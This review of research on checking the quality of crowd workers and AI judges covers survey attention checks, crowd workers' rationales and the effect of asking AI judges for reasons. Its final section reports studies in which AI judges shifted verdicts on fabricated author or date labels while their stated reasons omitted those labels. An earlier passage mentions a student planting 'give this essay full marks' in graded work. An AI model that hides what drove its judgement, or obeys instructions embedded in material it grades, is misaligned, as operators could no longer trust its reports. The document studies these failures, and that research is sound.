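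Some researchers now design attention checks to catch AI-generated responses as well as inattentive ones. In one such check, used for *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, participants saw two short lines of text and had to type only the highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capitals. The researchers excluded 69 of 509 people for a wrong or blank answer. A failure doesn't show whether the response was AI-generated or inattentive, and a person who typed "fish" would also have failed.

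A reverse shibboleth is a question that a language model can easily answer but almost no person can. A researcher might ask, "From memory, what are the first 40 decimal places of pi? If you don't know, write 'don't know'." A correct answer suggests that it came from a language model.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for detecting AI, including reverse shibboleths and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. They gave the tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, which let them measure false alarms. Five tests separated the two groups well, but the ordinary attention check did not. The most effective test used typing patterns, which show how someone produced an answer but not how good it is.

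Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, while every AI agent with simple instructions did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of the online failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23.

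Zhang and colleagues also found that the suspect answers could change a survey's results. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer statistically significant.

How common AI-written answers are remains disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the problem and conflate separate risks, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 6.0% on the same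 platform, but the two figures measure different things. Copying does not prove AI use, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. A platform could have few fully automated respondents but many people who get help with written answers, which is already a problem for researchers who rely on written justifications.

### What carries over to AI judges

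The tests that worked best for Zhang and colleagues detect whether a respondent is an AI system, which the operator of an AI judge already knows. The operator wants to know whether the judge did the work properly, which is what the older checks were for. But those checks rely on a link between following small instructions and doing the main task, since a bored person is likely to neglect both. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that instruction checks worked when the main concern was human error, whereas language models can reliably follow complex instructions.

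If an operator tells a judge to end its reasons with the word "heron" and it does, the judge has processed that instruction, but this is little evidence of how it weighed the work. The GPT-4 judge that chose whichever answer on Japanese etiquette came first could probably have passed such a check both times. Combining several checks would not help much either, because if a judge passes all of them every time, the covariances in Nakamura and Imai's framework are zero and provide no basis for an estimate.

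To check that a judge has processed page 14 of a twenty-page report, an operator can ask, in the judge's own instructions, for a fact that appears only on that page. This is safer than putting an instruction on the page itself. A judge that followed that instruction would show that it had processed the page, but also that it follows instructions in the work it is grading, which a student could exploit by writing "give this essay full marks".

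Such a question resembles the ones that Kittur and colleagues added. A right answer, like a genuine excerpt, is evidence that the judge had the text, but it doesn't show what the grade was based on. Gold items avoid this problem because they test the grade itself. They require work that someone has already graded reliably, but an operator can run a similar test on other work by planting an error in it and seeing whether the grade falls.

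## Experiments that required crowd workers to give reasons

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues required crowd workers who judged web pages to copy out the sentences that supported each verdict. These excerpts served as a check on the verdicts, in place of separate check questions. Kutlu and colleagues extended the analysis of this experiment in 2020.

### Three versions of one task

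The MTurk workers saw a search topic, a short description of what the searcher wanted, and a web page. They rated the page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The researchers used 700 pages that professional assessors had already judged for TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, and treated those judgements as correct. They collected five judgements per page in each of three designs, 10,500 in all. The tasks were open to anyone, had no qualification test or gold items, and paid five cents each.

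In the standard design, workers gave only a verdict. In the rationale design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers chose this length after workers in pilot studies, who had no guidance, copied too little to be informative. If the page's text had not helped them decide, for example because the topic called for pictures, workers typed a fixed sentence. This happened in about 10% of cases. In the two-stage design, other workers reviewed one worker's verdict and excerpt.

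The table shows how often the verdicts matched those of the TREC assessors, first on whether a page was relevant, then on TREC's three grades (not relevant, relevant, highly relevant). The figures for five judgements use a majority vote.

| Design | Relevant or not: one worker | Relevant or not: five judgements | Three grades: one worker | Three grades: five judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 84% | 47% | 74% |
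| Rationale | 80% | 92% | 64% | 84% |
| Two-stage | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% | 75% (with one reviewer) | 93% |

The assessors had judged 54% of the pages relevant, so a worker who always answered "relevant" would have scored 54% on the simple question. Single workers on the standard task beat that score by only 11 points. Those who had to supply an excerpt beat it by 26 points, even before anyone had looked at the excerpts. One verdict with an excerpt was almost as accurate as a vote among five workers who gave none.

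Providing an excerpt took experienced workers little extra time. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They made up 8% of the workers but did about half of the judging. Even they were slow at first, and their times fell more slowly when they had to provide an excerpt. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues cite, annotators who highlighted every telling phrase in a film review took about twice as long as those who only labelled it. The extra time may therefore be small only when workers have had some practice and are asked for one short excerpt.

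### Better work or different workers

Workers may have read more carefully because they had to find text to copy. Careless workers may also have skipped the task when they saw the extra box, since people on MTurk choose their tasks and the rationale task looked like more work than the standard one for the same pay. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned it for that reason.

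The researchers checked whether the rationale task had attracted more experienced workers. Some files had been lost, but in the 43% of the data that survived, the tasks with and without rationales had a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced workers. When workers had to give excerpts, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among the inexperienced and from 63% to 78.5% among the experienced. Experience is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the rationale task may still have attracted more careful workers.

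The Dawid–Skene statistical method estimates how reliable each worker is and gives reliable workers more weight in the vote. It raised the accuracy of five standard judgements from 84% to 86%, but accuracy on the rationale task stayed at 92%. Kutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that asking for excerpts had already kept out some poor answers. We can't tell from this result whether the people who would have given those answers left or did better work. As with the verifiable questions that Kittur and colleagues added, only better work would be likely to carry over to an AI judge.

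### Filtering verdicts by overlap

McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to decide which verdicts to discard. They expected workers who had read a page properly to copy similar passages, since each would want to finish quickly and would take the first good evidence they found. An excerpt unlike anyone else's would therefore suggest that the worker had not read the page properly.

To measure similarity, a program finds the longest stretch of text that two excerpts share, then looks for more matches on either side. The score is the proportion of the two excerpts' characters that match, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical text.

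Suppose five workers judge whether an animal shelter's page is relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog. Anna and Ben call it relevant and copy almost the same passage about adoption fees. Carl calls it not relevant and copies a passage about opening hours that includes one of Anna's sentences. Dina and Emil also call it not relevant, and copy a cookie notice and a list of sponsors. A simple vote gives the wrong answer by three to two. Suppose also that Anna's and Ben's excerpts have a similarity of 0.86, Anna's and Carl's have 0.41, and every other pair scores less than 0.4.

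The threshold filter works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of all ten pairs of excerpts.
2. Take the highest score, 0.86, and round it down to the nearest tenth, which gives a threshold of 0.8.
3. Keep each worker whose excerpt scores at least 0.8 against someone else's. Only Anna and Ben qualify.
4. Take a vote among those who remain. The page is relevant, by two to none.

The other filter, Top-N, keeps a fixed number of workers, which the researchers set at three. It goes down the list of pairs from most to least similar until it has three workers. It keeps Anna and Ben from the first pair and Carl from the second, so the page counts as relevant by two votes to one. Top-N must keep a third worker even when only two excerpts agree, whereas the threshold filter can keep a different number of workers for each page.

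On the 700 real pages, asking for excerpts raised the accuracy of a five-worker majority from 84% to 92%. Adding the threshold filter raised it to 96%, which cut the number of wrong verdicts from about 56 to 28. Using the Top-N filter instead raised it to 93%. On the three-grade scale, asking for excerpts added 10 percentage points, and either filter added another 7. The filters need several workers per page but no extra labels.

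A larger study by the same team, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), did not reproduce this result. It collected 24,955 judgements with excerpts on 4,991 pages. A majority vote matched the TREC assessors on 79.9% of pages without the threshold filter and 77.9% with it. With Dawid–Skene instead of a majority vote, the filter lowered agreement from 79.8% to 74.9%, a difference of about 245 pages. The second study used different topics, archived pages instead of live ones, and a different way of choosing pages, so it is hard to tell why the results differed.

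One possible cause is that the filter favors identical text regardless of its content. Suppose Dina and Emil had both typed the fixed sentence meant for pages with no helpful text. The researchers treated that sentence as an excerpt, so the pair would have a similarity of 1. The threshold would rise to 1, and the filter would throw out Anna and Ben, whose excerpts differ by a few words. This weakness could be worse in a panel of AI judges that share the same biases.

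The 2018 study shows how much other details of a task, such as the order of the pages, can matter. On a sample of 370 pages, a majority of five workers was right 67.3% of the time when pages from different topics came in random order, and 78.1% when workers finished one topic before starting the next. That 10.8-point difference is larger than the 8 points that five-worker majorities gained from the request for excerpts in the first experiment. All the workers in the 2018 study had to give excerpts, so it doesn't test whether asking for them helps.

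### A second worker checks the first

In the two-stage design, one worker judged the page and copied an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw the page, the first worker's verdict and the excerpt. Each reviewer either agreed or gave a new verdict, and explained the decision in free text.

In one example from McDonnell and colleagues, the first worker marked a page about rescue dogs "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted an excerpt about dogs that needed new homes. A reviewer noticed that the excerpt supported the opposite verdict and changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant". In another case, the first worker rated a page definitely relevant and quoted its invitation to view rescue dogs. The excerpt was sound, but the reviewer lowered the rating by one step because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably American, which the first worker had not considered.

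Overall, the first worker was right on 78% of pages. Review corrected another 18%, left 4% wrong and made no right verdict wrong. In the terms used earlier for screens, the hit rate was 82% and the false-alarm rate was zero. However, the final accuracy of 96% matches the result for five combined judgements. With a single reviewer, and ties counted as "not relevant", accuracy was 85%, so an operator who plans to pay for one reviewer should expect less than 96%.

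The experiment also doesn't show how much the excerpts contributed, because no group of reviewers saw the page and the first verdict without the excerpt. Some of the improvement must have come from having more people look at the page, and some may have come from asking the reviewers to write their own explanations. Five independent workers with the threshold filter reached the same 96% at the same cost.

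### What bad excerpts look like

Few contradictions are as plain as the one about rescue dogs. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, two of the researchers inspected 200 pages on which most workers had disagreed with the TREC assessor. They first judged each page themselves, without knowing anyone else's verdict, and then read the workers' 1,000 verdicts and excerpts. They attributed 36.7% of those verdicts to worker mistakes, which they sorted into four kinds.

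| Kind of mistake | Share of mistakes | Typical excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed relevant content | about 41% | A real passage from the page that is off the topic |
| Misunderstood the topic | 39.5% | A real passage on a related subject |
| Ignored the instructions ("spam") | 16.3% | Text from some other page |
| Excerpt contradicts the verdict | 3.3% | A real passage that satisfies the search |

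One topic was a search for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. A worker marked a page "Definitely Relevant" and copied a description of the disease. Anyone who compares that excerpt with the topic can see that the worker misunderstood the search. In another case, the search was for quotations from Sun Tzu, and a worker copied one from the page but marked the page "Definitely Not Relevant".

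Missed content is harder to detect. The excerpt is genuine and the verdict follows from it, so a reviewer has to search the rest of the page to find the mistake, which the excerpt was supposed to make unnecessary. An AI judge that skims a report could fail in the same way, by quoting a real sentence from the summary and overlooking a flaw in an appendix.

A program can find some spam by checking whether the excerpt occurs in the page. In the whole collection, Kutlu and colleagues found 2,878 judgements (11.5%) with text taken from another page. This check is easy and worth running, but it would have caught only about one in eight mistakes, since spam made up 16.3% of the mistakes and about 78% of the spam in the inspected sample used text from other pages. It would probably catch an even smaller share of the mistakes made by an AI judge that is given the right document and can copy from it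 accurately.

The excerpts also showed that some correct verdicts came from bad judgements. The researchers agreed with 51.2% of the 1,000 verdicts, but about 27% of those seemed to be right by accident. A worker might paste text from another page and still pick the correct label, since there were only two. An accuracy score counts this as a success, and a test with gold items usually would too. The sample contained only disputed pages, so the rate across all judgements could be quite different.

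Reading the excerpts sometimes led the researchers to doubt the experts instead. The researchers sided with the TREC assessor on only 51.5% of the 200 disputed pages. On a topic about folk remedies for a sore throat, the assessor seemed to have rejected pages that called their remedies "home" or "herbal", and the researchers preferred the workers' majority on eight of the nine pages they inspected. Of the 500 judgements on that topic, 184 were spam, so the majority could be careful even when many individual workers were not. The assessors had left no reasons, so the researchers could only guess at their thinking.

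Excerpts were least useful for "not relevant" verdicts, since an excerpt cannot show that something is missing. In the first experiment, one worker looking for a Minnesota Public Radio programme copied an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player, which at least indicated what the page was about. Others copied a programming error or the Latin filler text that designers put in unfinished pages. Some typed "N/A", and some used the fixed sentence about unhelpful text, which the researchers had meant only for pages where pictures mattered.

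These replies look careless, but some were reasonable answers to an impossible request. The page with the Latin text really was unfinished, and a worker who typed "N/A" may have read everything. A screen for empty reasons would wrongly flag such verdicts. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only with "relevant" verdicts, but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. They describe a later Arabic web search project by Hasanain and colleagues, which let assessors pick a reason for "not relevant" from a list or write their own if none fitted.

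### Reasons in the workers' own words

Workers can use free text to explain an absence, cite a rule or draw on outside knowledge. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, used free text for a task where these matter. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were not obvious. For instance, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but having a job in a city did not.

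In one experiment, 51 workers gave only answers. Another 116 gave an answer and had to explain it, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. The answers-only group was right 59% of the time. The group that had to explain was right 66% of the time at first and 71% after reconsidering.

The explanation came after the first answer, so writing it cannot have improved that answer. Workers may have taken more care because they knew they would have to explain their answers, or learned from the arguments they read about earlier sentences. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people dropped out, but Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that different kinds of worker stayed in each group. If the gain came from practice over a series of items, an AI judge that grades each item in a separate conversation would not get it.

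The choice of sentences is a more serious problem. The researchers picked 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, and the right answer for all of them was "true". The experiment with the two groups used ten of these. Anything that made people more likely to answer "true" would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if it would have caused mistakes on sentences where the right answer was "false".

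Drapeau and colleagues then compared their full procedure with spending the same money on more answers without explanations. The full procedure asked workers for explanations, showed them opposing arguments and kept only workers whose explanations were relatively complex. With a budget of up to $1.20 per sentence, it reached 84% accuracy. The answers without explanations reached 64% when combined with a statistical method and 58% with a majority vote. Extra answers stopped helping after three or four workers because most people got the hard sentences wrong.

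Kutlu and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, that a fixed budget is better spent on more labels than on justifications. The published results do not support that conclusion for the full procedure, though its advantage was smaller than the 20-point gap suggests. Without worker selection, the procedure only matched plain answers at a budget of 30 cents. The budget also left out the cost of the training questions used to select workers, and a procedure that rejects more people has to train more of them. The comparison did not include explanations without the opposing arguments, so it can't show whether explanations alone are worth paying for.

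Drapeau and colleagues selected workers by scoring their explanations with a readability formula, which rates long words and long sentences as more complex. Workers who usually wrote complex explanations were right 78% of the time after reading the opposing argument, but their first answers were right only 63% of the time, compared with 66% for all workers. The complexity of an explanation was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the answer it accompanied was right.

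A comparison by hand had looked more promising. The most accurate workers tended to refer to the rules, while the least accurate wrote short remarks or appealed to personal experience. But the paper's examples show that these impressions can easily mislead. Workers were asked whether Bush had lived in the United States, based on a sentence that mentioned him and "his secretary of state". An accurate worker argued carefully for the wrong answer, saying that Bush might have led some other country. A less accurate worker's blunt reason, "He was president", gave the fact that the rules call for.

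Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, asked workers for explanations because vague instructions can lead careful workers to different labels. If the instruction is to mark photographs of cats, one worker may include a tiger and another may not. Screening out "bad" workers doesn't solve this, and can lead an employer to reject honest work. In their procedure, workers labelled images, explained their labels where they disagreed with others, and then read one another's explanations. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking for the explanations did not by itself make the labels more accurate. One would expect this if the errors came from unclear instructions, since a worker who explains why a tiger is a cat has no reason to change the label. The explanation is still useful to whoever wrote the instructions.

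### Expressiveness and checkability

Free-text reasons let workers explain an absence, but also let them write anything. Kutlu and colleagues report that Alonso, in an early guide to crowdsourced relevance judging, made comments optional after finding that compulsory ones produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to remove automatically. Excerpts are easier to check because a program can test their source, length and overlap with one another. Some workers found excerpts too restrictive and asked for a comment box or a way to point to a map or a link.

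In a relevance task discussed by Kutlu and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues asked workers for only the first word of the sentence that decided their judgement, rather than a full reason. With three judgements per page, the version of the task that included this question was 82% accurate, against 75% for a simpler version. The first version also had more test questions and advertised each topic to attract workers who knew about it, so asking for the word may have contributed little to the difference.

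Drapeau and colleagues tried a form in which each argument had to cite numbered rules from the instructions. They hoped this would make arguments quicker to write and check, but workers found it cumbersome and the researchers went back to a plain text box. A language model can fill in such a form easily, so an operator could require both a rule number and an excerpt for every verdict. This would make false claims about the work easier to find. But the worker who confused a disease with its association could have met both requirements by citing the rule on relevance and copying the same genuine passage.

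## Effects of asking an AI judge for reasons on its verdicts

When McDonnell and colleagues asked crowd workers for excerpts, the workers' verdicts changed. If asking an AI judge for reasons also changes its verdicts, anyone who reads those reasons is inspecting a different judgement from the one the operator normally gets. Experiments on this question compare up to three kinds of judge. A verdict-only judge returns only a score or label, a reasons-first judge writes its reasons before its verdict, and a verdict-first judge gives its verdict and then explains it.

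### What can influence the verdict

A language model's verdict can depend only on the prompt and on the tokens (small pieces of text) it has already written. Let x be the prompt, r the reasons and v the verdict. A reasons-first judge picks its verdict from

P(v | x, r),

and a verdict-first judge picks it from

P(v | x).

Asking for reasons after the verdict can still affect the verdict, because the prompt x contains the request even though the reasons do not appear in the second expression. Chiang and Lee (2023) found such an effect in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each, such as coherence, and compared its ratings with human ones. Besides the three arrangements, they tried an open question, such as "How coherent is the summary?", that neither asked for reasons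 nor ruled them out. The table shows the correlations with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

| Prompt | News summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Open question | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Chiang and Lee suggest that a model which has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to people's. The results from the open question, which left out the words "score only", make this less convincing. ChatGPT mostly answered it with a bare number, yet it rated chatbot replies as well as when it had to explain its ratings afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping those words. Putting the analysis first gave the highest averages, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better.

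The order can also change how high the scores are. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had GPT models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 with no reasons, 3.26 with reasons after the score and 5.34 with reasons before it. An operator who sent everything above 4 to a reviewer would create very different workloads depending on the order. The November 2023 version averaged 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first, so the order made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the study doesn't show which scores were better.

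### Reasons and the spread of scores

Before a judge prints a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score. An operator with access to these probabilities can use the mean score, weighted by probability, instead of the most likely score. If 8 has a probability of 0.6 and 5 has 0.4, the most likely score is 8 but the mean is 6.8.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how a brief explanation before the verdict changes these probabilities. GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs, each with a known preferred answer. The explanation cut the standard deviation from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The spread also narrowed in every other setting they report. The next table shows how often four judges found the preferred answer, using the mean and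 counting a tie as half right.

| Judge | Scoring each answer: verdict only | Scoring each answer: reasons first | Picking the better answer: verdict only | Picking the better answer: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

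Asking for reasons made all four judges worse at scoring answers one at a time, though GPT-4o only slightly. It made the three small models better at choosing between two answers. Without reasons, Prometheus, a model built for evaluation, did no better than chance at choosing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to the judge committing to one line of argument as it writes, which removes its initial uncertainty about the score. This fits their results on single-answer scoring, where removing the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for operators who used the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 for those who used the most likely score, which contains no information about uncertainty. However, they tried only one prompt for eliciting reasons in each setting, and a better prompt might have reduced accuracy less.

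A narrow spread after the reasons does not mean that the judge would give the same score again. If S is the score, its total variance over many runs has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | r)] + Var(E[S | r]).

Part of the uncertainty in a judge's score remains after it has written its reasons, and Wang and colleagues measured this part. The rest comes from differences between the reasons it might have written. Suppose a judge praises an essay's style in half of its runs and gives it 8, and in the other half complains about a missing source and gives it 4. The score is certain once either text is written, but its standard deviation over many runs is 2. Someone who reads only one explanation sees a confident argument and no sign that the judge could as easily have given the other score. If the judge had been asked for only a verdict, the probabilities it assigned to each score might have shown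 this.

### Separating the order from the instruction

Most reasons-first prompts both put the reasons before the verdict and ask for more careful work. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, separated these two changes on a task where simulation supplies the right answer. The judges reviewed 228 small pieces of chip-design code, half of them faulty, and labelled each correct or buggy. Every prompt asked for some reason, so there was no verdict-only condition. The table shows accuracy for the three models that had gained most from the full reasons-first prompt.

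| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 69.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step check | 67.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Step-by-step check, then verdict | 86.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |

Asking for a step-by-step check after the verdict roughly tripled the output's length but did not significantly improve accuracy. Moving a short reason from after the verdict to before it raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and the step-by-step check gave most of its benefit only when it came before the verdict too. These results would be expected if the judge can use only the text it has already written. Tapwal and colleagues go further and lock the judge's evidence notes before it gives any score.

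The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The full reasons-first prompt made GPT-4.1 mini less likely to call code buggy, whether or not it was. Compared with verdict-first, the share of correct code it wrongly rejected fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. At these rates, reasons-first would produce fewer correct verdicts than verdict-first on any batch in which more than about three quarters of the code was faulty.

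In 15 verdict-first responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. For example, Gemma called one piece of code correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. A program could easily flag such contradictions, but this check would have caught at most 4% of the 384 wrong verdicts that the study's twelve judges gave with the verdict-first prompt.

### Judges that reason by default

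When a model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, that reasoning can influence the verdict even if the verdict comes first in the answer. A verdict-only prompt does not remove the hidden reasoning. The order of the visible answer should therefore matter less for these models, and Mahmud's results are consistent with this. For the five judges with hidden reasoning, the reasons-first prompt changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +3.1 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

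Some experiments compare judges with hidden reasoning turned on and off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 models scored 84.45 on a multilingual judging benchmark with reasoning and 75.57 without. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of answers about images, reports that reasoning consistently helped models with 8 billion parameters but made little difference for larger ones. In Mahmud's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97.4% of the time with or without hidden reasoning, although it wrote hundreds of tokens per answer even without it.

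*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found a similarly small effect on moral judgements. Switching reasoning on barely changed the overall agreement among five leading models (0.78 without, 0.79 with), though the amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question for one model to 2,639 for another. An operator can use these studies to decide whether to pay for hidden reasoning, but they don't show whether also asking for stated reasons would change the verdict.

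### Explanations for the gains

A common explanation for the gains is that writing reasons makes a judge apply the criteria one by one. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares six prompts for matching patients to clinical trials, and the best one on the development data had the model assess each criterion before combining the results. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges write their own rubric first. Verdicts then changed 16.1% less often when the two answers swapped places, while deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement. A stable rubric may therefore matter more than the amount of text, although stability does not guarantee accuracy.

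Mikhailov and colleagues provide evidence against the explanation that the benefit comes from considering one criterion at a time. Their twelve judges assessed five criteria either in one call or in five separate calls, with and without reasons before each verdict. They measured agreement with human preferences by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). If the explanation were right, separate calls with reasons should have done well, but for every judge they scored lower than a single call with reasons, by 3.0 points on average. The separate calls also produced reasons twice as long, which may have contributed to the drop.

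Compared with asking for a verdict alone, asking for reasons raised the average score by 1.4 points when the reasons and verdict came in a single call, and lowered it by 1.5 points when they came in separate calls. The rise is little evidence of better judgement, because it came from three weak judges that had often failed to return a readable verdict. They gained 7.0 points on average as more of their verdicts became readable. This implies that the other nine lost about half a point on average, and six of them declined.

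The data better support the narrower explanation that reasons help when the judge has something to work out. Tracing a circuit takes several steps, and a model that writes them down can build on them. *Multi-Crit* likewise found larger gains from reasoning when judges assessed work with verifiable answers than when they assessed open-ended responses. When the verdict is closer to an overall impression, there may be little to work out, and what the judge writes first can still push it towards one side.

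### Auditing a sample of verdicts

If an operator saves money by asking a judge for reasons on only a sample of the work, the sample may misrepresent the rest. Suppose the operator normally has GPT-4.1 give its verdict first, but audits it with Mahmud's full reasons-first prompt. On the correct code in that benchmark, the operator would see the judge wrongly reject 19% of the work in the audit, compared with 59% in everyday use. The auditor would read sensible reasons, but often for verdicts that the judge doesn't normally give on the same code.

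The operator can avoid this by letting the judge answer the usual prompt and asking for reasons in a follow-up message. The verdict is then the one the judge normally gives, but the reasons come too late to have influenced it. As Wang and colleagues point out, a rationale written after the verdict depends on that verdict and does not reflect the alternatives the judge might have chosen. Requesting reasons first for every item removes the mismatch but produces more text. GPT-4.1's typical output grew from 79 to 260 tokens when Mahmud switched to the full reasons-first prompt.

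An operator can measure how much asking for reasons changes a particular judge's verdicts by having it assess a few hundred ordinary items with the usual prompt, then again with a request for reasons added and everything else the same. Running the usual prompt a second time shows how many verdicts change by chance. If 9 of 300 verdicts change on a plain repeat and 39 change when the judge has to give reasons, the request probably accounts for about 30 changes, or one verdict in ten. If none of the 300 verdicts changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%.

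The operator has to compare the verdicts item by item, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 222 of Mahmud's 228 pieces of code correctly whether it gave its reasons before or after the verdict. With the reasons first, it missed two fewer bugs but wrongly rejected two more correct pieces, so at least four verdicts had changed. For numerical scores, the operator should also compare the averages, the spread and the number of ties.

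The operator can tell which arrangement is better only by comparing their verdicts with the correct ones on gold items where the two disagree. The test is also worth repeating whenever the model changes, since reversing the order of the score and reasons shifted the average score by two points in one version of GPT-4 but hardly at all in a version released five months later.

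## Whether AI judges report the irrelevant cues that moved them

To test whether an AI judge's stated reasons omit something that influenced its verdict, researchers add an irrelevant cue, see whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the reasons mention the cue.

### Swapping labels between two responses

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on six AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

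The judge read a question and two responses, followed by a one-sentence label for each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". In a second run, the researchers swapped the labels and changed nothing else. They had made the labels up, so the labels carried no real information about the responses. The judge had to return the number of the better response and then a brief reason.

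The material was 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. The six families of labels gave a response's date, its source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and level of education.

Two figures summarise the results. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of reasons that refer to the label. The verdict shift rate is less straightforward, because the paper defines it in two ways. In the methods, it is the share of pairs whose verdict flips when the labels swap. In the tables, it is a difference between two selection rates:

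shift = P(first response wins | new, old) − P(first response wins | old, new).

In *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled "new" and in 42 when it was labelled "old". At least 30 verdicts therefore flipped, but as many as 86 could have, because 58 flips in favour of the new answer and 28 in favour of the old one would give the same 30-point difference.

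The two definitions should give similar results for a label that pushes nearly every verdict the same way, but they may not for a label such as gender. If a judge favoured female authors for ten stories and male authors for ten others, its shift would be zero, even though the label had determined twenty verdicts.

### Large shifts, few mentions

The table shows some contrasting results. A positive shift favours the first label of the pair.

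| Judge | Labels | Material | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New / old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | New / old | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | New / old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | New / old | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated / uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human / language model | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
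| Claude 3 Haiku | Old / young author | Stories | 29 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black / White author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's result for dated stories is the starkest. At least 71 of its 100 verdicts changed when the dates were swapped, yet none of its 200 reasons mentioned a date. GPT-4o's shifts were smaller. It favoured "expert" over "unknown" answers by 18 points and "human" over "unknown" answers by 7, and its reasons mentioned neither label. Gender was the only family of cues that no judge mentioned on either kind of material, and the shifts there were small, from −6 to +4.

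Averaged over all judges and labels, judges mentioned the label in their reasons in about 10% of cases for factual answers and 2% for stories. Marioriyad and colleagues also conclude that labels influence judges more on stories, but the date shift was smaller on stories than on factual answers for five of the six judges, all except Claude 3 Haiku.

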